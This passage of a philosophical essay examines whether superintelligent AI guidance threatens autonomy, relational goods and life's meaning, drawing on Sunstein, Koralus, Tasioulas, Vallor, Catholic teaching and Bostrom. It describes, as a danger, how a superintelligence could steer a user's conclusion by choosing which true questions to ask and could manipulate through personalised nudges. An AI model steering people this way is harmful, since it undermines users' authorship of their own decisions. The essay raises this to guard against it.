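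### From the cafeteria to the Choice Engine

An AI could try to respect autonomy by leaving every option open and only making the better ones easier to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who advocate such nudges, say a nudge must forbid nothing, leave economic incentives largely unchanged, and be easy to avoid. The Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging* gives their example of a school cafeteria whose manager puts the healthier food at eye level but still lets pupils choose chips.

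Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, call this approach libertarian paternalism and defend it. It is paternalistic because it steers people towards what would make them better off, and libertarian because they remain free to choose something else. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, add that people should make better choices "as judged by themselves".

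A nudge that treats everyone alike can miss the people who need it. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes graphic warning labels on sugary drinks that had less effect on people with poor self-control than on others. The average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the labels. Sunstein therefore wants "Choice Engines", which ask people about themselves and then recommend options. A Choice Engine that only listed suitable pension plans might not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one would make employees click through several warnings before choosing a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan.

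In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that Choice Engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity, provided that the law guards against deceptive or manipulative ones. He thinks AI could guide people's choices well because it need not share human biases, such as the tendency to give present costs too much weight. For example, it could remind a buyer that a car costing $800 more will save her $8,000 over ten years.

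### Koralus's dilemma

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks nudging becomes dangerous when AI does it on a large scale. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) begins with a dilemma. Modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, and the stakes keep rising. Without AI, they risk becoming overwhelmed and losing their agency, especially if they compete with people who use it. But if AI routinely frames their choices, their own priorities will shape their lives less and less, and they will lose their autonomy. Koralus borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" to describe this loss of autonomy.

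Personalization, which Sunstein proposes as a remedy for crude nudges, makes it harder to meet his own demand for transparency. A cafeteria manager influences one meal a day, and everyone in the queue sees the same layout, so parents who dislike it can complain together. An AI could influence nearly every decision a person makes without anyone else seeing how. If it shows you a warning about sugar and shows your neighbour nothing, the two of you have no shared experience to argue about. The public might get a general notice that its AI contains nudges, but Koralus thinks this would be as useless as the cookie banners on websites.

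Koralus also doubts that anyone would buy an AI that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a soft drink. He infers that many personalized nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the AI. This goes too far, since people do pay for software that locks them out of their favourite websites. But he is right that it matters who is in control, because a nudge carries out the decision of whoever ordered it, which may be a health agency rather than the user.

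Koralus also argues that the more people approach their choices through an AI's model of the world, the less they learn from the world itself. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could sensibly accept a pension based on their final salary without much thought. When employers and governments changed the system, people needed financial habits they had never had reason to form. Enrolling everyone in an index fund by default may help them today but leave them just as unprepared for the next change. A superintelligence would probably notice that change before they did, which weakens the argument considerably. Koralus replies that letting an AI revise its own model and values would be a dramatic surrender of sovereignty, which may be true but is a separate objection from the one about learning.

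His most serious reason would apply however much the AI improved. People discover what they value partly by making decisions, so an AI that helps with most of their decisions will also help form the standards they use to judge those decisions. These include the standards they would use to decide whether to keep consulting the AI.

### Agents that help people inquire

Koralus proposes AI that works more like philosophy than rhetoric. Rhetoric aims to win people over, whether or not that helps them find the truth. A philosophical question can lead you to change your mind by your own judgment, no matter who asked it. Suppose your watch has stopped without your noticing, and you look at it, conclude that it is noon, and happen to be right. Asked whether you knew it was noon, most people say no, and so give up the idea that a justified true belief always counts as knowledge. The conclusion is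 their own, even though someone else thought of the example.

The goal is a judgment that would stay the same if you considered further relevant questions, a state Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", after the Greek word for questioning. You can reach it without asking all the questions. For example, if you have stocked your fridge with care, you can eat whatever is in it without much thought and your choice would probably survive reflection, but it probably wouldn't if you had filled the fridge with cake and champagne. A delivery app that shows a hurried customer the most popular dish in the area may lead him to a choice he would reject if he stopped to think and realized he doesn't care what is popular.

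Koralus's model for the AI is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure her students have faced the main questions about a subject and doesn't mind if they still disagree with her. Koralus wants users to own and control their systems, keep their deliberations private, and choose among sets of questions that different communities have developed. These are design principles, and he acknowledges that such a system would be hard to build.

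Teachers have used simpler versions for years. One program covered the case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed students interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. It periodically asked the students whether the doctors should let him die, then gave them information that might make them reconsider. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) describes this program as one of the forerunners of its own, more ambitious proposal.

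One objection to the artificial moral advisor is that its user remains too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result, and if the machine broke down she might decide little better than before. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that to improve people morally more than human teaching does, AI would have to strengthen their capacity to decide for themselves.

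Imagine the lawyer back at her firm, asking whether to leave. A directive AI would tell her to go, summarize the evidence from her diaries and from similar careers, and answer any objections. She could read its reply in five minutes. Lara and Deckers's assistant would ask what she herself thinks she should do. Suppose she answers that she should leave because teaching is more useful. The assistant would then examine her answer and help her act on it:

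1. It checks her facts. She expects to finish work at four o'clock, so it shows her how many hours new teachers actually work.
2. It asks what she means by "useful", which could mean that pupils would learn more or that she would feel more needed.
3. It tests her logic. She says money doesn't matter, yet she has ruled out every school that pays less than a certain salary.
4. It compares her view with ethical theories and common opinion. It might ask what she owes the trainees who depend on her, whom she hasn't mentioned.
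5. It considers her condition. She has slept four hours and has just heard about her colleague's promotion, so this may be a bad night to decide.
6. Once she has decided, it advises her how to carry out the decision, for example when to give notice.

She speaks first and makes the final decision. But the process may take weeks, and a person who is already overwhelmed may not welcome more questions, so the first half of Koralus's dilemma remains. It also seems perverse for an AI that knows the answer to withhold it from someone who has thought hard and now wants to hear it. A sensible compromise would be for the AI to wait until she has reached her own provisional answer, then say what it thinks if she asks.

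### Who chooses the questions

Lara and Deckers say that their assistant should not start from its designers' values, or even from the user's, but it is hard to see how it could work without any values. Pointing out that a view is uncommon, for instance, suggests that this is a reason to doubt it. They also expect the assistant to be more persuasive than a human partner, partly because people would trust its record, and they suggest that it could win more trust by matching its user's personality. They welcome this as an aid to good arguments, but it would aid bad arguments just as much.

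The difficulty grows with the AI's ability. Suppose 20 questions bear on the lawyer's decision and she has time for five, which can be chosen in 15,504 ways. If a superintelligence can predict what she would decide after considering each set, it can probably find one that would lead her to leave the firm and another that would lead her to stay, without telling her anything false. She would do all the reasoning herself and feel sure the conclusion was her own.

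Koralus recognises the danger that a sophist can look like a philosopher. He requires the AI to seek the truth and to aim at a judgment that would survive the questions it left out. This rules out the crudest steering. If the lawyer resigned only because nobody had mentioned her pension, she would change her mind when somebody did. But Koralus also allows that tutor and student may both reach equilibrium while holding different views. If leaving and staying would each survive every relevant question, the order of the questions could determine which one she settles on first. Even an AI with no wish to steer her would have to choose which question to ask first, and it would know which decision each choice would lead to.

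The lawyer and her friends could limit the AI's influence by drawing up the list of questions before it saw her diaries and having it ask them in random order. A second AI could also argue for whichever option she was about to reject. These measures would make the conversation clumsier, since a good question usually follows from the last answer, and they wouldn't eliminate the AI's influence.

Still, a lawyer who has answered five skilfully chosen questions has practised judging facts and weighing reasons, and she can explain why she left. The Socratic method therefore meets much of Mill's concern, but a superintelligence that used it could still be the main author of her life, which would trouble Raz.

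### Losing a skill or moving it to a higher level

People may be able to keep using their judgment without making every decision themselves. Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing and has funded Koralus's work, has published an essay on this possibility, *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* The essay distinguishes technologies that augment people by extending what they can do, configure them by arranging their choices, simulate them by proposing judgments like their own, and replace them by acting for them. One technology can do several of these at once.

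Even replacement need not destroy a skill. Autopilots correct a plane's course without the pilot's input, but pilots still know how to fly and now supervise. Automated systems remove posts from websites, while people write the rules and review disputed cases. Cosmos Institute describes the human faculty in such cases as "reorganized into new layers". Similarly, the lawyer might let the AI run her week under rules she wrote, such as no marking on Sundays, and review its decisions at the end of each month.

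Cosmos Institute then doubts that this is enough, because people learn to deliberate by deliberating. The pilots it describes can supervise because they know how to fly. The lawyer made her own decisions for 46 years before she had an AI, so she can draw on that experience to supervise it. One of her pupils, who has asked an AI about everything since she was six, might be reviewing kinds of decisions she has never made. If a reviewer sometimes overrules the AI and can say why, that is a good sign that judgment has moved to a higher level rather than disappeared.

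Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein's *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works. As its advice improves, following it becomes more reasonable, and people get less practice making their own decisions. Their judgment then falls further behind the engine's, which gives them still more reason to follow it. Each year's advice also partly shapes the next year's preferences, until the engine recommends what its own advice has led people to want. Neither problem would show up in Sunstein's measures of welfare and freedom of choice. The capacity for self-rule would also become more unequal, because people who already deliberate well would use the engine as a tool, while others would hand their judgment over to it.

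This is probably the best recent statement of the argument from lost practice. But the spiral continues only if people care only about getting the best result each time. The lawyer can agree that the AI plans lessons better than she does and still plan her own on Thursdays, because she wants to be someone who can plan them. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly judgment fades when people rely on AI.

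### Influence, delegation and attention

Defenders of nudging reply that there is no neutral alternative. Thaler (2008) gave a session in *Master Class 2008* subtitled "Why it is impossible not to nudge". An employer can enrol staff in a pension by default, leave them out by default, or make everyone choose, which takes up their time whether they like it or not. Koralus answers that framing makes little difference to many choices. He adds that a town that grew over centuries has a layout, but that doesn't mean anyone planned it.

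The defenders are right that influence itself can't be the problem, since any AI that speaks must mention something first. But having to arrange the options doesn't entitle anyone to arrange the lawyer's life around a result they have picked for her. Their reply also doesn't answer Mill's point about practice, because a pupil still has to choose her lunch even when the cafeteria is badly arranged.

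Delegation is harder for critics to answer, because people can decide for themselves to let someone else decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that autonomy can describe a whole person or one area of her life. If the lawyer lets the AI invest her savings because she would rather think about other things, she gives up control of one area to live as she wants. Koralus's fridge example supports her case, since people can rely on an arrangement they have thought about and still own their choices.

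Later in his book, Mill denies that freedom includes the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that would end the freedom that justified the choice. The lawyer can cancel her arrangement whenever she likes, so it isn't slavery. But the right to cancel does little to protect her freedom if she can no longer manage without the AI, or if the AI has also been telling her what to value. In the second case, she would be judging the arrangement by standards the AI gave her.

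Guidance can also free attention for more important things. Cosmos Institute quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilization advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. If the AI compares electricity tariffs for the lawyer, she has more time to work out why a bright pupil has stopped handing in homework. She makes dozens of such judgments in a school day, so Mill could hardly call her faculties idle. But the benefit depends largely on how people use the attention they save. Cosmos Institute estimates that people around the world spend five hours a day on social media, video and music platforms, and that recommendation algorithms steer about a fifth of their waking lives. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that people spend many of the hours they save on platforms where algorithms also choose for them.

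These replies defeat the general claim that relying on a wise adviser makes people less autonomous. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that someone loses autonomy when an AI guides nearly all her important decisions for many years, including decisions about what to care about. However kind the AI is, she loses the practice Mill valued and the authorship Raz valued, though she might still be better off overall if she would otherwise have chosen disastrously. The lawyer may lose very little, having had half a lifetime of practice and now having a classroom full of problems to solve. The pupil who has consulted an AI since she was six could lose much more, and she would have no earlier self to compare with the person she had become.

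## The case that the central human goods cannot be supplied by a machine

The lawyer's mother is 81 and can no longer dress herself. A robot run by the AI could lift, wash and feed her without losing patience. The lawyer and her sister have quarrelled over who should visit. The AI has enough information about both women to draft an apology that the sister will probably accept. But it can't forgive the lawyer on her sister's behalf, and its care can't replace a daughter's Sunday visits.

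Some philosophers and religious thinkers hold that many of the most important goods consist in something a person does, or in how people relate to each other, so no adviser can supply them, however capable it is. This argument goes further than the worry about autonomy, because it applies even to people who make all their own decisions.

Often, when a machine can't supply a good, the wisest human friend couldn't either. Nobody else can be brave for you, and only the person you wronged can forgive you. Friendship is different, because the usual reason for thinking a machine can't be a friend is specific to machines, namely that they feel nothing. That could be true of today's systems and false of later ones.

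### Tasioulas's humanistic ethics

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that many computer scientists and economists treat ethics as an optimisation problem, in which the right act is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall. His main example is *Human Compatible* (2019) by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Tasioulas thinks the objections to this view are fatal. If enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat a few Christians, the sum of preferences could favour it. People's preferences may also come from prejudice, false information or long adaptation to oppression. Ethics is concerned with what we should prefer, so existing preferences can't be its final measure.

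A defender could count only the preferences people would have if they were better informed, as Yudkowsky proposed. That would correct for the false information, but it would protect the Christians only if well-informed Romans no longer wanted the show.

Tasioulas's alternative starts from the idea that many different goods make a life better, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and that no common unit measures them. In an example close to the lawyer's case, he says teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single profession is best for her. The lawyer's question to the AI may therefore have no single right answer. A superintelligence could rule out the careers that would make her miserable and still leave teaching, boatbuilding and tax law, none of them better than the others. Tasioulas thinks people have good reason to make such choices themselves, because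 doing so expresses and develops their characters.

Tasioulas also cares about how a result is reached. A cancer patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis, whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But Tasioulas thinks something would be lost if a robot judge sentenced a convicted defendant, even if the robot were less biased, because it isn't a fellow citizen and can't answer for its decision as a human judge can. It is hard to say how much this loss matters. A man facing five years from a prejudiced judge and three from a fair machine would probably, and understandably, choose the machine.

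The last element is participation. Tasioulas follows Raz in holding that wellbeing mainly consists in engaging successfully with worthwhile pursuits. If it were only pleasure, a government could make everybody better off by putting an effective happiness drug in the water supply. On Tasioulas's view, the drug could not provide the main part of wellbeing, because people have to engage in the pursuits themselves. For the same reason, he doubts that a basic income could make up for the loss of fulfilling work unless people found other activities to replace it. If he is right about wellbeing, a machine could at most give people better pursuits and a better chance of success in them.

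### Vallor on practical wisdom

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, explains why some of these pursuits take practice. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she builds on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act well in it. People acquire it by acting, getting things wrong and trying again. She finds related accounts of moral self-cultivation in Confucian and Buddhist thought.

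Debate about care robots had mostly concerned the patient, but in her earlier paper *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Vallor asked what happens to the carer. When the lawyer helps her mother dress, she learns when to fasten a button and when to wait while her mother struggles with it. If an AI told her through an earpiece to wait, her mother would get the same help that morning, but the lawyer would not learn to see for herself when to wait.

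Vallor argues that robots could also help carers to keep caring, and she doesn't conclude that families should refuse them. A daughter who has lifted her mother at three in the morning may have no patience left by breakfast, and after months of exhaustion she may learn resentment instead of kindness.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares today's AI to a mirror. Developers train AI on records of what people have said and done, and it reflects those records back, enlarging some parts and leaving others out. She worries that people who take guidance from AI will repeat old patterns when they need new ones.

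This describes a system that learns by imitation, and a superintelligence might learn in other ways too. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat one of the strongest existing programs. However, AlphaZero could learn from the clear result of each game. A machine caring for somebody's mother would have no comparable measure of whether it had cared for her well, so it would have to rely more heavily on what people say about good care. But human reformers had no clear measure of whether they were right either. Those who campaigned against slavery drew on old scriptures and the testimony of people who had been enslaved, and a machine could reason from the same material.

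### Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, argues that "intelligence" means different things when applied to machines and to people. Engineers call a machine intelligent because of the tasks it performs, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, the note counts both step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of a truth as parts of human understanding. In its account, people understand through their bodies and in the company of others, and their desire for truth ultimately leads towards God. It says that a person can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data could match this.

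The Vatican note is just as firm that AI can imitate empathy but can't have it, because empathy means grasping what another person is living through, and the body plays a central part in emotion. Yet the Vatican accepts that AI can contribute to human growth if it helps people form genuine connections. VanderWeele and Teubner, in the Harvard considerations, likewise want AI to encourage people to turn to one another. By this standard, the mother's robot should encourage the sister to ring rather than give both daughters an excuse to stay away.

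In this teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, whatever their skill or success. An unconscious patient has as much of it as a surgeon.

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has often returned to the subject. In an address published that December (Holy See Press Office, 2025), he distinguished access to vast amounts of data from the ability to find meaning in it, which requires people to face the core questions of their existence. The earlier note denied only that AI can "currently" replicate moral discernment, but in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo makes the stronger claim that no computing system, however sophisticated, can create a conscience or a heart that gives itself.

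He repeated much of this to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, he told them that machines are tools and should not have legal status or make life-or-death decisions. O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026), a Brazilian report of the speech, quotes his reasons: AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, don't mature through relationships, and don't know from within what love or friendship means. He added that giving them a legal identity could hide the people responsible for harm.

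*Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the theme of Leo's message for Lent 2027 is "Let us embrace fragility". The Vatican department that announced the theme criticised the dream of a humanity that recreates itself without limits, which fairly describes what Bostrom and Pearce hope for. The theme also quotes Saint Paul, "My grace is sufficient for you", which points to a difference between Catholic teaching and Tasioulas, who objects to happiness that people receive without doing anything. For a Catholic, the greatest good is a gift that nobody can earn, but a machine cannot give it. Peters similarly says that spiritual growth consists in love, which greater intelligence doesn't bring.

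### Confucian and Buddhist accounts

In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call a son dutiful merely for feeding his parents. Dogs and horses are fed too, he says, so what is the difference without reverence? By that standard, the robot could meet all the mother's bodily needs and still leave her daughters' duty undone. Confucius also says that if he doesn't take part in a sacrifice himself, it is as if he had not sacrificed at all. The philosopher Roger Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), interprets the tradition as saying that people are made up of the roles they live, such as daughter, teacher and friend. On that reading, a woman who hands over her share of her mother's care gives up some of who she is.

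This comes close to the Vatican's view of relationships without relying on a creator or an immortal soul. But some Confucian scholars would give AI a larger part in moral life. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues argue that a robot should rebuke people who ask it to do wrong, even if this is impolite. If the lawyer asked the AI to tell her mother she had flu so that she could skip a Sunday visit, it would refuse and tell her that she was wrong to ask. Confucian ethics values honest criticism, even of rulers and parents, and Zhu and colleagues think that a robot's rebukes could help people reflect and grow in virtue. They would count the ability to rebuke as one test of whether a robot is a moral agent, whereas the Vatican reserves moral agency for humans. Still, the rebuke could only prompt the lawyer to visit, and she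 would have to spend the time with her mother herself.

Buddhism has a precedent for the superintelligent adviser. By tradition, the Buddha was far wiser than his followers and wanted only their good. Yet in the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of his sayings, he tells them that they must make the effort themselves, since buddhas only point the way. An AI would face the same limit, though it could still be an excellent teacher. Pure Land Buddhists put less weight on effort and trust in the power of Amida Buddha to bring them to a realm where they can awaken, but they would hardly expect the same of a machine.

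Scholars of Buddhism disagree about how welcome such a teacher would be. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), proposes an ideal of "machine enlightenment", which combines technical skill with ethical excellence. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent self, so they have less reason than Catholics to draw a sharp line between people and machines. Peter Hershock is warier in *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), because digital systems compete for the attention that Buddhist practice tries to train. If an AI calmed the lawyer whenever she was angry, she might not get any better at noticing her anger.

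Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has an android called Mindar that preaches sermons. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared robot and human preachers in a natural experiment at a Buddhist temple and a randomised one at a Taoist temple. In both, people found the robots less credible and showed less religious commitment after hearing them. An online experiment suggested that listeners want a preacher to have a mind that can choose and feel. A superintelligence would preach far better sermons than these robots and might persuade people that it had such a mind, but it would find it harder to show that it had given anything up for what it taught, as a monk has.

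### Supplying a good and enabling it

Suppose the AI cures the mother's arthritis, so that she can dress herself and go out. It makes the family rich enough for the sister to give up the second job that kept her from visiting more, and it finds a neighbour who also likes bridge. The AI has not supplied friendship or a daughter's love, but it has removed the illness, poverty and isolation that were keeping the mother from both, and she may soon have nearly everything she lacked.

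A machine that cannot supply these goods can therefore still help people, and the critics mostly agree. The Vatican welcomes technology's remedies for "countless evils" and thinks AI could raise living standards for whole peoples. Tasioulas wants AI to make work safer and more fulfilling. Their argument is a reason to reject the drug in the water supply and a robot that replaces the daughters, but not a reason to refuse the cure.

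A robot that enables family care can end up replacing it, even if nobody intends it to. If her mother seems content with the robot, the lawyer may start to visit only every other Sunday, then once a month. The family could check for this by comparing the number of visits and calls in the six months before and after the robot arrived. A benevolent AI could keep that count and mention it to the daughters.

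Help can also remove chances for people to grow closer. The sisters might have reconciled while taking turns to drive their mother to hospital, and a cure would end those journeys. That loss is real but small compared with the arthritis. No decent person would leave a mother in pain so that her daughters could practise patience, and families without illness still have quarrels to mend and children to raise.

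### Which claims need religious premises

Tasioulas's claim about participation doesn't depend on God existing, and neither does Vallor's claim that people learn to care by caring. Researchers could test Vallor's claim by following families with and without robots. The good of devotion, however, does depend on God existing. If God exists, the AI can teach the lawyer Greek so that she can read the Gospels, but it can't love God for her. If he doesn't, nobody can have that good, though people may still gain a great deal from the practice.

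Claims about what machines lack fall in between. An atheist can agree with Leo that present systems feel nothing and so can't be friends. The claim that no computing system could ever have a conscience needs a further premise. *Antiqua et Nova* supplies one by placing the freedom of the will in the soul. The philosopher John Searle offered a secular one in 1980, when he argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Someone who accepts neither should leave open whether a later machine could be a real friend, though even a machine that was one would not be the lawyer's sister.

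Dignity is the hardest case. USCCB's report on the encyclical's launch, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, includes the statement that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". Most atheists would accept this, but they need to explain why it is true without appealing to God. Tasioulas considers the suggestion, from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, that people matter because others love them. He replies that this seems circular and would leave unloved people without worth. He thinks appealing to God's love instead raises serious metaphysical and ethical problems, and he leaves open whether a purely naturalistic account can succeed.

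A superintelligence would make the question of what gives people worth more urgent. If their worth came from their intelligence, the machine would matter more than any of them, and the lawyer's mother would matter less if her memory failed. Anyone who rejects these conclusions, religious or not, has to base her worth on something other than what she can do.

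## Whether life keeps its meaning when human effort is no longer needed

The lawyer's mother would matter just as much if she never did another useful thing, but most people want what they do to make a difference to somebody. The lawyer gets up at six partly because her thirty students would learn less algebra if she stayed in bed. If the AI could teach them better, she would have to find another reason. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if machines did everything useful better than they could. He sets aside the risk that AI goes wrong and the politics of sharing what it produces.

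### From shallow to deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". A few jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says these could include the jobs of priests, prostitutes and politicians. Everyone else would have an income and nothing they had to do. Bostrom proposes a culture of leisure, in which people would learn to enjoy conversation, sport, art and nature. In *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Hammerton (2024) finds this proposal persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical precedents.

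The culture may change more slowly than the technology. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that by now people would hardly need to work. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom guesses that people work about a quarter less than they did then. They have spent most of their extra wealth on buying more, often to outdo one another. That rivalry could continue in utopia, since only one billionaire can own the longest yacht. But it wouldn't bring jobs back, because nobody would pay a person to do what a machine does better and more cheaply.

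Under deep redundancy, unpaid effort loses its practical point too. Suppose the lawyer retires and plans to get fit and learn Italian. Tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept. The AI could write Italian into her brain, although this would be much harder. It would have to read billions or trillions of connections between her neurons, work out what they encode, calculate changes that would add Italian without disturbing her memories or personality, and then make them. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so studying should stay useful for longer than most work.

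Bostrom's most provocative example is parenting. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes his claim that, once machines are perfect substitutes, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom finds that people value many things largely for their practical benefits, even when they think they value them for their own sake, and that these things lose their appeal when people's presence no longer helps. This is probably true of exercise, since many people who run every morning would stop if running did nothing for their health, looks or mood.

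It is less convincing about parenting. A father who reads to his daughter at bedtime isn't only trying to improve her reading. Bostrom conceded to Bi that replacing the father with a machine copy would lose something of value, the continuation of his relationship with his daughter, even if she never noticed.

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People arrange their days around earning money for rent and brushing their teeth, and nobody knows what people would be like if they never had to do anything.

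In what Bostrom calls a plastic world, people could also alter their minds and bodies at will, and so remove any distress about being useless. In a review, Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has finished hundreds of thousands of them. Peer never feels bored, even though his life is boring. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with that life and could stop worrying about redundancy. But changing how people feel doesn't solve the problem for anyone who thinks Peer's life is missing something.

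### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility, beginning with the good that is easiest to secure.

The first is pleasure. He thinks it may be the most important single good in utopia, and that people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. Pleasure would give a hedonist everything she wants, but like Nozick's machine, it leaves out contact with reality and real activity.

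Richness of experience, which Bostrom calls "experience texture", gives people something to take pleasure in. They could contemplate beauty, truth or goodness, as believers have imagined souls doing in heaven. With a better mind, the lawyer might read Dante with a great critic's insight. She might eventually run out of great books, a worry that Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on his blog Astral Codex Ten takes from Bostrom. Bostrom is unsure whether she would, but he points out that some pleasures don't fade with repetition. The 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. The lawyer could therefore still understand and appreciate things, but only as an audience.

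A person who sang in a choir or danced would be using her own powers, and would more easily meet Tasioulas's demand that people take part in worthwhile pursuits. People do these activities for their own sake, so they need no result to justify them. But the activities also have little at stake, so they don't offer the experience of trying to bring something about and possibly failing.

Artificial purposes provide that experience. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into 18 holes with a club, so dropping it in by hand wouldn't count. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from machines. They would need practice and nerve, and they would sometimes fail. But the golfer's only reason to get the ball into the hole is that she has decided to.

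Ties to other people and to traditions can give the lawyer a reason to make an effort that she didn't invent. Suppose her sister asks her to speak at a family wedding. The AI could write a funnier speech, but her sister wants the one she writes. Similarly, if robots performed a family's rituals, even perfectly, the family would not have kept up its tradition. Bostrom expects most of the natural purposes left in utopia to come from ties like these.

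This is his best answer, but it works only if the other person's wish is sincere. Bostrom suggests that you could give a friend a purpose by making your own happiness depend on what she does. Alexander finds such schemes a little gimmicky, and imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. If the lawyer learned that her mother wanted her Sunday visits only to keep her daughter busy, the visits would lose much of their point. An AI that arranged such wishes for people with too few ties to others would probably spoil the wishes in the same way.

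Relationships may also fill too little of a very long life. If people lived for a thousand years, twenty years of raising children would take up 2 per cent of their lives.

Bostrom hopes that once people no longer had urgent reasons for acting, they would notice others that the urgent ones had obscured. These "quiet values" include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that they would satisfy people unlike Bostrom. He complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered enormously in many past societies. Utopia could accommodate honour and perhaps large families, but people could pursue conquest only in games.

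Whether such a life is meaningful depends on what meaning is. As Hammerton explains, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it requires people to turn towards the good in a way that produces value, which people whose effort is entirely redundant could not do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough, and develops a theory of meaning on which it can be. Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh lost meaning against gained pleasure. The weighing matters because centuries of health and delight more than make up for no longer being useful if usefulness is a minor good, but might not if it is one of the main things that make life worth living.

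### Games as the ideal of existence

The philosopher Bernard Suits had imagined a world without useful work in 1978, and concluded that people would spend their lives playing games. Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, the third edition of his book, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which a hurdles race illustrates:

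- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line before anyone else;
- permitted means, such as running and jumping;
- rules that forbid a more efficient way, such as running round the hurdles;
- a willingness to accept those rules because the activity would be impossible without them.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the legal philosopher John Danaher, describes Suits's utopia, in which machines read people's minds. If you want a house, you think of it and the machines build it. Nobody has to do one thing to get another, so there seems to be nothing to strive for. People therefore need an activity in which they strive but whose value doesn't depend on a further result. Suits argues that games meet this need perfectly and concludes that playing them is the ideal of human existence.

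*The Grasshopper* (2018), a review of the third edition, questions whether only games would be left. Someone learning the piano isn't obviously setting herself an unnecessary obstacle. Suits could say the obstacle is her refusal to let a machine play for her, but she wants to play music, which is a different experience from listening to it. If he counted this as a game anyway, almost anything people do for its own sake would be a game, and his conclusion would be much less striking.

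The review also criticises Suits for assuming that perfect mental health would make sexual partners as easy to obtain as yachts. Other people have desires of their own, so even in utopia you might find nobody who wants to play tennis with you. This counts against Suits's picture of a world in which everyone has everything, but it eases Bostrom's problem, because winning somebody's friendship would still take effort that no machine could make for you.

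Critics also question whether games could make an endless life worth living. If utopian games resemble ours, even chess might become tedious after ten thousand years, and if they are completely different, nobody today can tell whether a life spent on them would be worth having.

Alexander worries that knowledge itself would ruin sport. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years, weightlifting would become a contest in following instructions. Athletes could partly protect themselves by not asking for the forecast, as football fans avoid the score before watching a recording. Keeping a contest fair would be harder if people could buy new bodies. Sporting authorities would have to regulate muscles as they now regulate racing cars, and Alexander suspects the real competition would move to arguments over the rules.

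Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) defends a future close to Suits's. Sharpe's undergraduate thesis, *Challenging Utopia* (2023), explains the severance problem, which is that automation may cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could try to restore the link by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia" in which they stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games and similar pursuits. He doesn't regret the loss of jobs, because he thinks paid work is bad for most people.

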